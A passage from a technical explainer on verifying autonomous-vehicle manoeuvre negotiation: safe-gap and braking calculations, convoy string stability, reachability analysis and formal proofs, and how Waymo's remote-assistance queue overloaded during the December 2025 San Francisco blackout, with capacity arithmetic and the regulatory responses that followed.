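*Self-stabilizing manoeuvre negotiation* also allows for arbitrary corruption of a machine's stored data. Its algorithms recover within a limited period and then keep manoeuvres safe even if the radio loses messages for an unlimited time. The guarantee does not cover the recovery period, so the cars need another safeguard until it ends.

Engineers can also use the model to test the code. They take sequences of events from the model, including lost and late messages, and check that the program responds as the model does. *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with Uppaal* (2025) combines modelling, verification and testing for software that is not used in road traffic. Tests cover only some possible sequences, but they can reveal errors such as a timer that starts at the wrong moment.

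When the cars come from two manufacturers, there are two programs to compare with the model. Each company may correctly prove that its own car keeps to the lease, but if they count the 6 seconds from different moments, as in the earlier example of the four-second promise, A can still be in the lane when C's promise ends. The companies therefore need one shared model of the messages, and each has to retest its code against that model after every software update.

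## Checking distances, braking and the stability of convoys

A protocol can pass every test in a model checker and still lead to a crash, because the model takes physical quantities as given. In the lane change, A may enter once C is holding a long enough gap, but the model does not specify how long the gap must be. For example, C might be 40 metres behind A when they agree that C will slow down while A moves over. Every message arrives and both cars store the same times. Just as A enters the lane, before C has slowed, traffic ahead forces A to brake as hard as it can. C brakes too, but hits A at about 41 km/h.

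### The gap C needs behind A

C needs enough room to stop behind A even if A makes an emergency stop. The calculation has three parts:

- **Reaction distance:** C keeps travelling at 30 m/s until its brakes start to work. If that takes 0.5 seconds, C covers 15 metres.
- **C's braking distance:** A car with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs *v*²/2*b* to stop. C brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 75 metres.
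- **A's braking distance:** A brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s and travels another 39 metres before it stops. C can use that stretch of road as well, so engineers subtract it.

The gap is therefore

*v*<sub>C</sub>*t* + *v*<sub>C</sub>²/2*b*<sub>C</sub> − *v*<sub>A</sub>²/2*b*<sub>A</sub> = 15 + 75 − 39 = 51 metres.

With exactly this gap, C stops just as it reaches A's bumper. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

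| Case | Reaction distance | C's braking distance | A's braking distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 m | 75 m | 39 m | 51 m |
| C can brake at only 5 m/s² | 15 m | 90 m | 39 m | 66 m |
| C reacts 0.3 seconds later | 24 m | 75 m | 39 m | 60 m |
| C has already slowed to 25 m/s | 12.5 m | 52 m | 39 m | 26 m |

In the second row, C declares that it can brake at 6 m/s² but manages only 5. A then accepts a gap that is 15 metres too short, and C could hit A at 44 km/h. Somebody therefore has to vouch for the declared figure before the cars may use it. The extra 0.3 seconds in the third row could come from a slow computer, a late message or brakes that take time to build up pressure.

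The last row shows how much negotiation shortens the gap A needs before changing lanes. If C stays at 30 m/s during the 4 seconds A needs to change lanes, it closes in by 20 metres, so A has to start with a gap of 71 metres to have 51 left at the end. If C first slows to 25 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s², it closes in by about 6 metres and only 26 metres need to remain, so the cars can begin the manoeuvre 32 metres apart.

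The harder A can brake, the longer the gap C must leave. A could promise to brake no harder than 6 m/s² while C is close behind, which would reduce the gap from 51 metres to 38. But A would then take longer to stop for an obstacle ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast warn in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that too strict a limit on braking would cause more collisions of other kinds.

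### When the formula is valid

The formula is a simplified version of the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced. German traffic law similarly requires that a driver be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) translates this rule into a logical formula so that a program can check driving decisions proposed by a language model.

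RSS makes the rear car responsible for keeping the distance. In a lane change, however, A creates the gap by moving in, so A has to calculate the distance using C's figures.

The full RSS formula also covers the case where the rear car is accelerating when the front car starts to brake. If C were speeding up at 2 m/s² during its reaction time, it would need 56 metres instead of 51. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) assumes that the rear car brakes comfortably rather than making an emergency stop. With a comfortable rate of, say, 3 m/s², the required gap grows to 126 metres. Two manufacturers could therefore both say that they follow RSS but require gaps that differ by more than a factor of two, and so disagree about whether A may enter.

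The original formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is correct if the distance between them is smallest at the end, as it is here because C brakes less hard than A. Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose C brakes at 8 m/s² and A at only 4. C would stop within 71 metres and A within 78, so the formula requires no gap. But C is faster at first and gains about 9 metres on A before their speeds match. With any smaller gap it would hit A, even though its calculated stopping point is behind A's. Koopman and colleagues therefore also calculate the gap needed at the moment when both cars have the same speed, and use the larger result.

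Both versions assume that each car brakes at a constant rate. Koopman and colleagues list several reasons why real braking differs:

- Downhill, gravity works against the brakes. A slope of 5% would lengthen the gap from 51 to about 55 metres.
- In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning.
- Brakes get weaker when they overheat or get wet.
- Owners fit better tyres and brakes, so the car in front may stop faster than its manufacturer expected.

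### String stability

A safe gap between two cars does not guarantee that a line of cars will drive smoothly. If the leader slows by 1 m/s and each follower slows by 10% more than the car in front of it, the eighth follower will slow by more than 2 m/s. A convoy is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass back along the line.

A convoy's stability depends on how its cars choose their following distance. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) proves that no ordinary linear controller can achieve string stability if it is designed to keep a constant distance and reacts only to the distance to the car in front. Keeping a constant time gap instead can solve this. With a time gap of 1 second, a car stays 25 metres behind at 25 m/s and 20 metres behind at 20 m/s. When the car ahead slows down, the follower's target distance shrinks, so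 it doesn't have to brake as hard.

The time gap still has to be long enough for the car's delays. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, consider a car whose engine and brakes carry out each command after a lag of up to *τ*<sub>0</sub>. The car's software corrects for differences in speed and for errors in the distance. For a car that relies on its own sensors, the time gap *h* has to satisfy

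*h* > 2*τ*<sub>0</sub>.

The factor of two comes from two limits on how strongly the car reacts to a difference in speed. The lag makes the car overshoot if it reacts too strongly, but if it reacts too weakly, it gets too close and has to brake harder later. In the limiting case, the strength of the reaction has to be below 1/(2*τ*<sub>0</sub>) and above 1/*h*, which is possible only if *h* is greater than 2*τ*<sub>0</sub>. The proof shows that a longer gap is enough, but it doesn't show that every shorter gap fails.

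Radio lowers the limit because the follower can react to the acceleration of the car ahead before the distance changes. If *k*<sub>a</sub> is the weight that the follower gives to this information, between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

*h* > 2*τ*<sub>0</sub>/(1 + *k*<sub>a</sub>).

With a lag of 0.5 seconds, a car without radio needs a time gap of more than 1.0 seconds to keep the convoy stable. With radio and a weight of 0.7 on the data it receives, it needs just under 0.6 seconds. If it also receives data from the second car ahead, the gap can shrink to about 0.4 seconds, according to Ma and colleagues' formula for several predecessors.

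*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) derives a similar rule from a simple traffic model in which each driver adjusts to a target speed that depends on the distance ahead. In this model, the time gap must be at least twice the time the driver takes to adjust. If it is at least four times the adjustment time, disturbances die out without oscillation and the cars are guaranteed not to collide.

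Ordinary string stability gives no such guarantee, as Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*. The gap formula also shows this. At 25 m/s, a time gap of 0.6 seconds is 15 metres. If all cars brake equally hard and react within 0.5 seconds, they need 12.5 metres, so 15 is enough. But a car that brakes at 6 m/s² behind one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 26 metres. Engineers therefore have to check string stability and braking distances separately.

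### What happened in real convoys

Most of the measurements concern adaptive cruise control, which uses a car's own sensors and no radio link to follow the vehicle ahead. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven models from two manufacturers, all from the 2018 model year, over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable.

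They then confirmed the result for one model by driving eight identical cars in a line. The leader slowed by 6 mph, and by the end of the line the disturbance had grown to 25 mph. The last car's cruise control then switched itself off. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a later version of the study that gives 19 mph instead of 25. Either figure means the disturbance grew by roughly a fifth with each follower.

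Other tests that Korbmacher and colleagues review support the same conclusion. In one, five cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. Taking this as the lag in the simple rule gives a stable time gap of 3.4 to 5 seconds, but the international standard for these systems provides for only 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. In a trial with seven cars on public roads, convoys of more than three or four cars became too unstable. But when 21 cars drove around a circular track, a single car with a long time gap smoothed out much of the stop-and-go traffic.

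Radio communication lets vehicles follow each other much more closely. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, report that earlier experiments with real cars achieved time gaps of about 0.25 seconds in convoys of similar vehicles and 0.3 seconds in mixed ones. At 25 m/s, a 0.3-second gap is 7.5 metres long.

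The researchers' own system keeps a constant distance, so that more cars can get through a green light. In several hundred starts on a former airfield in Berlin, a diesel car followed another car at a distance of about 3 metres without a critical situation. The speeds were low, and one of the lead cars was limited to 30 km/h. The researchers left a larger gap for emergency braking as a precaution.

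Massow and colleagues accept that this design is not string stable and limit the length of the convoy instead. Each car receives a number from the car ahead, adds one and passes it on. When a car's number exceeds the limit, that car changes to a time gap, which splits the convoy. To estimate the limit, they measured how much more acceleration the follower's software demanded than the leader's. With an excess of 3.1%, the convoy could have 17 cars before the last one exceeded an acceptable acceleration.

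That estimate depends heavily on which cars are in the convoy. When a petrol car led instead of a hybrid, the same settings produced an excess of about 15%, which would limit the convoy to four cars under the researchers' formula. The tests also used only one follower, so the limits for longer convoys are extrapolations.

### When a convoy loses its radio

A convoy that relies on radio has to spread out if the link fails. At 25 m/s, widening the time gap from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds adds 10 metres between each vehicle and the one ahead, so the first follower drops back 10 metres relative to the leader, the second 20 and the eighth 80.

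The cars cannot do this instantly. If each follower opens its own gap over 20 seconds, it drives 0.5 m/s slower than the car in front of it, and the eighth drives 4 m/s slower than the leader. If they do it in 5 seconds, the eighth has to average 16 m/s less than the leader, which on a motorway brings it down to about 32 km/h. Each car makes a sensible correction of 10 metres, but together they create an obstacle for the traffic behind, an emergent hazard that no test with two cars would reveal.

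Widening the gap slowly after the radio link fails is also dangerous, because the cars are too close to rely safely on their remaining sensors until the gap has opened. The follower loses the radio signal at once, and according to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, that signal may determine about 80% of its control action.

Böhm and colleagues gradually widen the gap between vehicles as the radio connection gets worse. They tested this with four 1:10 scale vehicles and artificially delayed the messages. After the first increase in delay, the vehicles kept their distances by changing how they weighted the data from the vehicles ahead. After the second increase, this was no longer enough, so the last vehicle dropped back until the connection improved. A vehicle that changes its time gap also has to notify all the vehicles behind it, which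 may be difficult when the connection is poor.

Böhm and colleagues proved that each vehicle's control remains stable while the delay varies. Their design avoids collisions once the distances have settled, but they did not analyse collisions while the distances are widening, which they leave to future work. That phase matters most for a safety case. Until someone has analysed it, designers could have the convoy drive with the longer gap whenever the connection is poor, or limit the number of cars. Given how the commercial systems performed, ordinary adaptive cruise control should not be the fallback without further checks.

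### Reachability analysis

The gap formula covers two cars braking in a straight line. Reachability analysis, which is more general, computes every position and speed a vehicle could have at each moment, given its limits and those of its surroundings. If two vehicles' sets of possible positions never overlap at the same moment, the vehicles cannot collide.

Take A and C with the gap of 51 metres. Each may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake as hard as it can. Measured from where C's front bumper is at the start, the possible positions are:

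| Time | Front of C | Rear of A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 51 m |
| After 2 seconds | 48–64 m | 85–105 m |
| After 4 seconds | 72–136 m | 90–167 m |

The cars cannot collide in the first 2 seconds, whatever they do. After 4 seconds the sets overlap, but this doesn't prove that the cars would crash. A crash would require A to brake hard while C braked too late, too gently or not at all. Engineers can remove such cases by adding a rule for C, such as braking at 6 m/s² within 0.5 seconds if A brakes. An agreement between the cars similarly rules out some of the actions that each would otherwise have to allow for.

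The result also depends on what engineers count as unsafe. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) examines a controller that follows the car ahead. The controller passed when the criterion was a minimum distance, but in a simulation with real driving data it followed very closely at high speed. When the researchers added a time gap to the criterion, the controller failed, and they had to modify it before it passed.

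### UnCoVerCPS: checking each manoeuvre while driving

Calculating all reachable positions for a realistic car takes too long to do from scratch on the road. The EU project UnCoVerCPS, in which Heß and colleagues developed their message protocol, therefore does most of the work in advance:

1. **Validate the model.** Engineers take the car on test drives and record how it moves. They then set the limits for unknown parameters, disturbances and measurement errors wide enough for the mathematical model to reproduce every recording.
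2. **Build a manoeuvre database.** A computer calculates a set of short manoeuvres, the orders in which the car may perform them and how far it could stray from each one.
3. **Check online.** At every time step, the car's software looks up which manoeuvres are possible and tests them against the current traffic.
4. **Keep an emergency manoeuvre available.** The software approves a manoeuvre only if the car can follow it with an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as standing still.

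The last step avoids having to predict traffic far into the future. If the software finds no safe next manoeuvre, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre it has already checked. Other programs, such as one for changing lanes, can choose only from approved manoeuvres, so an error in them cannot make the car leave the safe set.

Heß and colleagues expect this to require very little physical testing, because the test drives only have to validate the model and need not cover every traffic situation. But the drives must cover every state in which the car will operate. If C's test drives never included a full load, the database may contain manoeuvres that a fully loaded C can't perform. The online check also considers only the types of worst-case behaviour by other road users that someone has chosen to include.

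### Negotiating over areas instead of paths

In UnCoVerCPS, cars negotiate for exclusive access to regions defined by position and speed, and don't have to agree on exact paths. For the lane change, the gap calculation gives the border between A's region and C's. C needs 90 metres to react and stop. A starts 51 metres ahead and travels at least 39 more before it stops, so it stops at least 90 metres ahead of C's current position. C therefore promises that it will always be able to stop before a line 90 metres ahead of its current position, and A promises not to stop until its rear has crossed that line. As they drive on, they move the line forward. The region has to include time and speed because A is still on C's side of the line when they agree.

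Each car can then move freely within its region, and neither manufacturer has to reveal how its software plans a path. If C can brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 105 metres to stop and could end up 15 metres inside A's region. The check in C's software will prevent this only if it uses the correct braking rate.

This also supplies the distances that the spatial proof by Kamali and colleagues leaves out. The space reserved for each car includes its braking distance, but the model doesn't give that distance in metres, so engineers have to calculate it before the proof applies to a particular pair of cars.

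In *Hierarchical Approach for Safety of Multiple Cooperating Vehicles*, Jain, Heß and colleagues (2017) extend the idea to group manoeuvres. They model each car as a set of modes, such as following a lane, opening a gap, changing lanes and emergency braking, with equations of motion for each mode. A computer calculates the reachable sets for all the cars together and stores the safe combinations. On the road, the car initiating a lane change picks the combination that needs the least overall acceleration and proposes it by radio, and the others accept or decline.

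During the manoeuvre, a controller keeps each car inside a region slightly smaller than the agreed one, to leave room for errors in its model of the car. If any car leaves its agreed region, the cars abort the manoeuvre and switch to an emergency plan, such as braking to a standstill in their own lanes. The approach can also include cars without radio. If such a car slows down and seems to be making room, the software infers a region from this behaviour and monitors whether the car stays inside it.

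In Jain and colleagues' simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle. A second car, in the next lane, slowed at 5 seconds, the first car began to move over at 8 seconds, and the second car then accelerated back to 9 m/s. The researchers chose the manoeuvre by hand because they had not yet modelled the part of the software that negotiates. They also note that the more uncertain a car's behaviour is, the more of its region the controller has to give up, until hardly any room is left.

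The designers would need a separate emergency plan for A and C at each stage of the manoeuvre. Early on, A could return to its old lane, and later it would have to complete the change. Braking to a standstill in one's own lane isn't a complete plan, because A is in two lanes halfway through.

### Proofs for any number of vehicles

A third approach is to prove mathematically that a set of driving rules is safe. Engineers model the cars as a hybrid system, which combines sudden decisions, such as starting to brake, with continuous motion. The proof uses symbols for speeds and braking rates instead of specific numbers, so it covers every combination of values that meets its conditions.

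Loos, Platzer and Nistor did this in *Adaptive Cruise Control* for cars that coordinate on a motorway. According to a web page for the paper, each car slows down if it is too close to the car ahead and speeds up as soon as it is at a safe distance. According to *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, this was the first computer-checked proof for a distributed motorway system with any number of cars.

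A proof that cars will not collide can cover any number of them because collisions in a lane happen between neighbours. It only has to show that every car can always stop behind the one ahead. Lane changes are harder to cover because each one creates new neighbours, and the distances between them must be safe at that moment. Such a proof does not establish string stability, since cars in a line could all keep safe distances and still brake harder and harder towards the back.

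The proof can also cover a rule that leaves the driving software some freedom. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats RSS as such a rule. As long as two cars are a safe distance apart, they may accelerate and brake freely within their limits. Otherwise, they must carry out a prescribed response in time. Software from different manufacturers can follow the same rule, which is useful when cars negotiate with unfamiliar cars.

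In aviation, researchers have used a hybrid-system proof to look for errors in the design of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which was on board both aircraft at Überlingen. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds at which an instruction to climb or descend is safe under precise assumptions, and proved the result. They then compared it with the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with their theorem. Each conflict gives the designers a specific situation to examine, though it doesn't mean that the aircraft would have collided, because a later instruction might still have separated them.

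### The cost of worst-case margins

All these methods guarantee safety by assuming the worst case, which requires longer gaps between vehicles. If A were certain not to brake, C would need less than 5 metres to react and match A's speed. The other 46 metres allow for an emergency stop that will almost never happen. In a convoy of 5-metre cars at 25 m/s, increasing the time gap from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds reduces the capacity of a lane from 4,500 to 3,000 cars an hour.

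Bad weather makes the difference much larger. Assuming a car on ice can brake at 1.5 m/s², C needs 107 metres when both A and C are on ice, and 276 metres when A has reached dry road but C is still on ice. Koopman and colleagues argue that nobody would want to use a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill.

Designers face a similar choice when they decide how long a car should wait for a radio update on the position and speed of the car ahead. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013) analyse this choice in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*. A longer wait makes an update more likely to arrive, but the car ahead could have started to brake in the meantime, so the waiting car must limit its acceleration more. The best waiting time depends on the quality of the radio link, and a time chosen for an empty test track may be a poor one in dense traffic.

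One way to avoid overly large margins is to vary them with conditions. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small domains, such as dry level road or wet downhill road, each with strict limits on grip, slope and braking. Engineers can then prove that a certain gap is safe within each domain. The car may use messages from other vehicles to work out which domain it is in. The remaining uncertainty is whether it has identified the right one.

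Both negotiating cars have to identify the domain correctly, and it must not change before they finish. If C reaches an icy patch just after A has started to move over, the gap that was right for a dry road is too short, and C lacks the grip to widen it quickly. The cars should therefore calculate the gap for the worst road surface that either could reach before the manoeuvre ends, and C should decline the request if it cannot provide that gap.

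## Checking the off-board side under overload and loss of contact

In off-board negotiation, a remote operator or server has to reply while the reply is still useful. Engineers therefore need to check how many requests the operator or server can handle at once, and what the machines do when replies are late or contact fails. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested a large fleet in this way.

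### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. The staff advise the car but do not steer it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed replies.

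Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for a few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so it began to recall cars. Requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

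SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments, describes a fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car out of the way. That was more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the surge cannot explain it. Later, a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a second fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, presumably because hundreds of cars still had to get off the streets.

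Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts confuse the two figures, including a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, that refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but this percentage does not measure how long the car blocked the road first. When city supervisors asked about that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to answer.

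Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that outside experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo attributed the jam to a backlog of requests, which means many requests did get through, though some cars may also have lost contact. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. If so, the jam was largely an emergent hazard, arising from hundreds of cars sending requests to the same team.

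### Calculating the capacity

At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars. But in February it had told US senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. To work out capacity, engineers also need to know how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. An invented fleet can illustrate the method.

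Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 40 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Each employee can answer two requests a minute, so the team can answer 80. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, so the fleet sends about 13 a minute. That is 17% of capacity, and the team looks much larger than necessary.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every 6 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 133 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 80. A queue forms and grows until the cars still moving send only 80 requests a minute, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests.

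Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the number of cars at that point:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of things in a system, *λ* is the rate at which they enter, and *W* is the average time they stay. If two customers a minute enter a café and each stays for 10 minutes, there are 20 customers inside on average. In the blackout, the system is the group of moving cars. The staff release 80 cars a minute and each drives for 6 minutes, so 80 × 6 = 480 cars are moving and the other 320 are standing still.

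By the same law, dividing the 320 stopped cars by the 80 released each minute gives an average stop of 4 minutes, of which the answer takes only 30 seconds.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. It ignores random fluctuations, which would make the queues somewhat longer.

| Change to the blackout case | Answers per minute | Moving cars | Stopped cars | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
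| No change | 80 | 480 | 320 | 4 min |
| Each answer takes 60 seconds | 40 | 240 | 560 | 14 min |
| Cars need help after 3 minutes | 80 | 240 | 560 | 7 min |
| 60 staff instead of 40 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 40 s |
| Cars need help after 12 minutes | 64 | 768 | 32 | 30 s |

The second and third rows are realistic dangers, because staff need longer to make sense of a jammed intersection than an empty one, and stopped cars create confusing situations for the cars behind them. If all the cars start to need help at the same time, about 200 will be stopped after 6 minutes and about 310 after 20, so an operator who takes 15 minutes to react will be too late to prevent most of the jam.

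### Waymo's changes

Waymo has reduced the number of requests, as in the last row of the table. A Waymo product director told the supervisors that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there don't need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

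In the example, halving the number of requests works better than hiring 50% more staff. But before dropping the confirmations, engineers should find out how often staff told a car to wait, because some of those answers may have prevented a collision. The blackout marking is also an off-board message, so they need to test what happens when it arrives late or covers the wrong streets.

### Clearing a jam as one system

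Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

Suppose five cars stand nose to tail in a narrow street, and the one in front was the last to ask for help. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they will first tell four blocked cars to go. If a quarter of all answers are wasted like this, the 40 staff release only 60 cars a minute, and the number of stopped cars rises from 320 to 440. Smith warns that poor handling of the queue can make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

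A better system would record which car is blocking which and start with the request whose answer frees the most cars. If the cars are blocking each other in a circle, staff have to choose one to reverse. When the cars belong to different companies, as in the Austin standoff, no single team can give orders to all of them.

Smith also raises the possibility that staff reached the cars but the cars' software rejected every suggestion. Engineers should therefore measure capacity by how many cars drive off rather than by how many answers staff send.

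### Failures with a common cause

A fault tree for a stranded fleet might have an AND gate with three inputs: dark traffic signals, no mobile network and no remote staff. Suppose each occurs for one hour in 1,000. If they were independent, all three would coincide for one hour in a billion, or about one hour in 114,000 years, and engineers could reasonably ignore the combination.

But one power cut can cause all three failures. If the power is out for five hours every ten years, they occur together for one hour in about 17,500, which is 57,000 times as often as multiplying their rates predicts. Measuring each rate more precisely would not reveal this error, because it comes from multiplying the rates as if the failures were independent.

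Axios reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and Waymo's own facilities lost power. The power cut also brought the city's emergency line about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Ambulances and fire engines were therefore most likely to need clear streets when Waymo's cars were most likely to block them.

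The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it slowed down along with the replies to the cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed both delays to the surge in requests. The 31 calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total over five hours, so on average they occupied about half of one phone line. A few employees with no other duties could probably have answered them promptly.

To find common causes, engineers can list what each service needs, such as electricity, a network, a building, trained staff and a particular version of the software. Anything listed for both a service and its backup needs its own entry in the fault tree, with its own probability. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has called for mandatory backup remote operations.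 A second centre in another city would protect a fleet against a local power cut but not against a fault in software that both centres use, and it would relieve a surge in requests only if it had spare staff.

### Testing the fallbacks

A fallback is what a machine does when an agreement fails or contact is lost. Engineers can test the fallbacks of a whole fleet in simulation and then repeat critical cases with a few real cars on a closed track. They should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, for example that no car blocks a traffic lane for more than two minutes.

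1. **Delay:** Engineers hold back every reply by a second, then by 10 seconds, a minute and five minutes. The cars have to discard replies that are out of date. In the lane change, if a roadside unit tells A that the gap is long enough and the message arrives 2 seconds late, C has already come 10 metres closer. Engineers also check that a car that repeats its request does not take up several places in the queue.
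2. **Partial loss:** They disconnect half the staff, one mobile network or only one direction of the link, so that cars can send requests but get no replies. As at Überlingen, people may not notice that a service has partly failed, so the test should measure how long it takes staff and cars to detect the problem.
3. **Total loss:** They disconnect every car at the same moment during the busiest hour and record where each one stops. If the cars are supposed to park at the roadside and a neighbourhood has 100 cars but only 30 free spaces, 70 cars will be left in traffic.
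4. **Recovery all at once:** They reconnect every car together. With 800 requests and 80 answers a minute, the last car waits 10 minutes even if no new requests arrive. Cars that are blocking traffic should therefore come first. No car should carry out an instruction from before the interruption without checking that it still applies.

The engineers then combine the tests. They might simulate together dark signals, a 60-second answering time, half the usual staff and a busy hotline, since one power cut could cause all four.

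Simulation can't show whether an ambulance dispatcher will reach the right person by phone. SFMTA wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans and test them with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. The requirements would increase with fleet size. Koopman has similarly urged Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

### When stopping is the hazard

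A stopped car can cause a serious crash on a motorway. If A has stopped in C's lane just past a bend, and C needs 90 metres to stop but can detect A from only 70 metres away, C will hit A at about 56 km/h.

In a city, a stopped car is more likely to obstruct someone than to cause a serious crash. On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It had documented several cases of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flashing lights, flares and smoke. It called on developers to focus on the problem immediately, announced meetings to hear their solutions and warned that it would use its enforcement powers.

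The letter names no company and does not mention the blackout. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets it as aimed at Waymo, which operated driverless cars in 11 US cities. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, the standard for systems that are unsafe even when nothing has malfunctioned. By that reasoning, a car that stops as designed can still be defective if it stops in front of an ambulance.

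Engineers disagree about what an acceptable fallback is. The SAE standard for levels of automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a car reaches when it can't continue. Smith argues that this concept needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over. A level 4 car has to be able to handle the situation itself.

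Designers can make such stops less likely by having the car ask for help earlier. At 10 m/s, a car that sends its request 300 metres before an intersection has 30 seconds to get an answer. If none arrives, it can turn onto another road or park before it reaches the intersection. A car should also never wait for a reply in certain places, including railway crossings, fire station exits and streets too narrow for an ambulance to pass it. It should enter them only if it can leave without help.

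### What California's regulators did

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles (California DMV, 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and when officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The department can also limit a fleet's size or where it drives. In November it banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after what it considered dangerous incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

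The capacity calculation could help set a limit on fleet size. If 40 staff can answer 80 requests a minute, and each car drives for 6 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, the team can support at most 80 × 6.5 = 520 cars without a lasting queue. A sensible limit would be lower, to allow for random fluctuations and slower answers.

Companies must now also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars got stuck at once. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles had previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. However, the rule covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. It would therefore leave out stops that ended with the car driving on by itself, which made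 up more than 96% of Waymo's stops, including any that lasted long enough to delay an ambulance.

The utilities commission does collect data on the shorter stops, but San Francisco can't see the details because Waymo claims confidentiality. In May, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. They found that its reply addressed their question and approved an expansion of its service, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that driving safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. Neither the 30-second rule nor this approval required Waymo to show publicly that it has enough remote staff for another blackout.

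On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) reported that policies and qualifications for remote staff vary widely between companies, and asked NHTSA to investigate.

### Warehouses and drones

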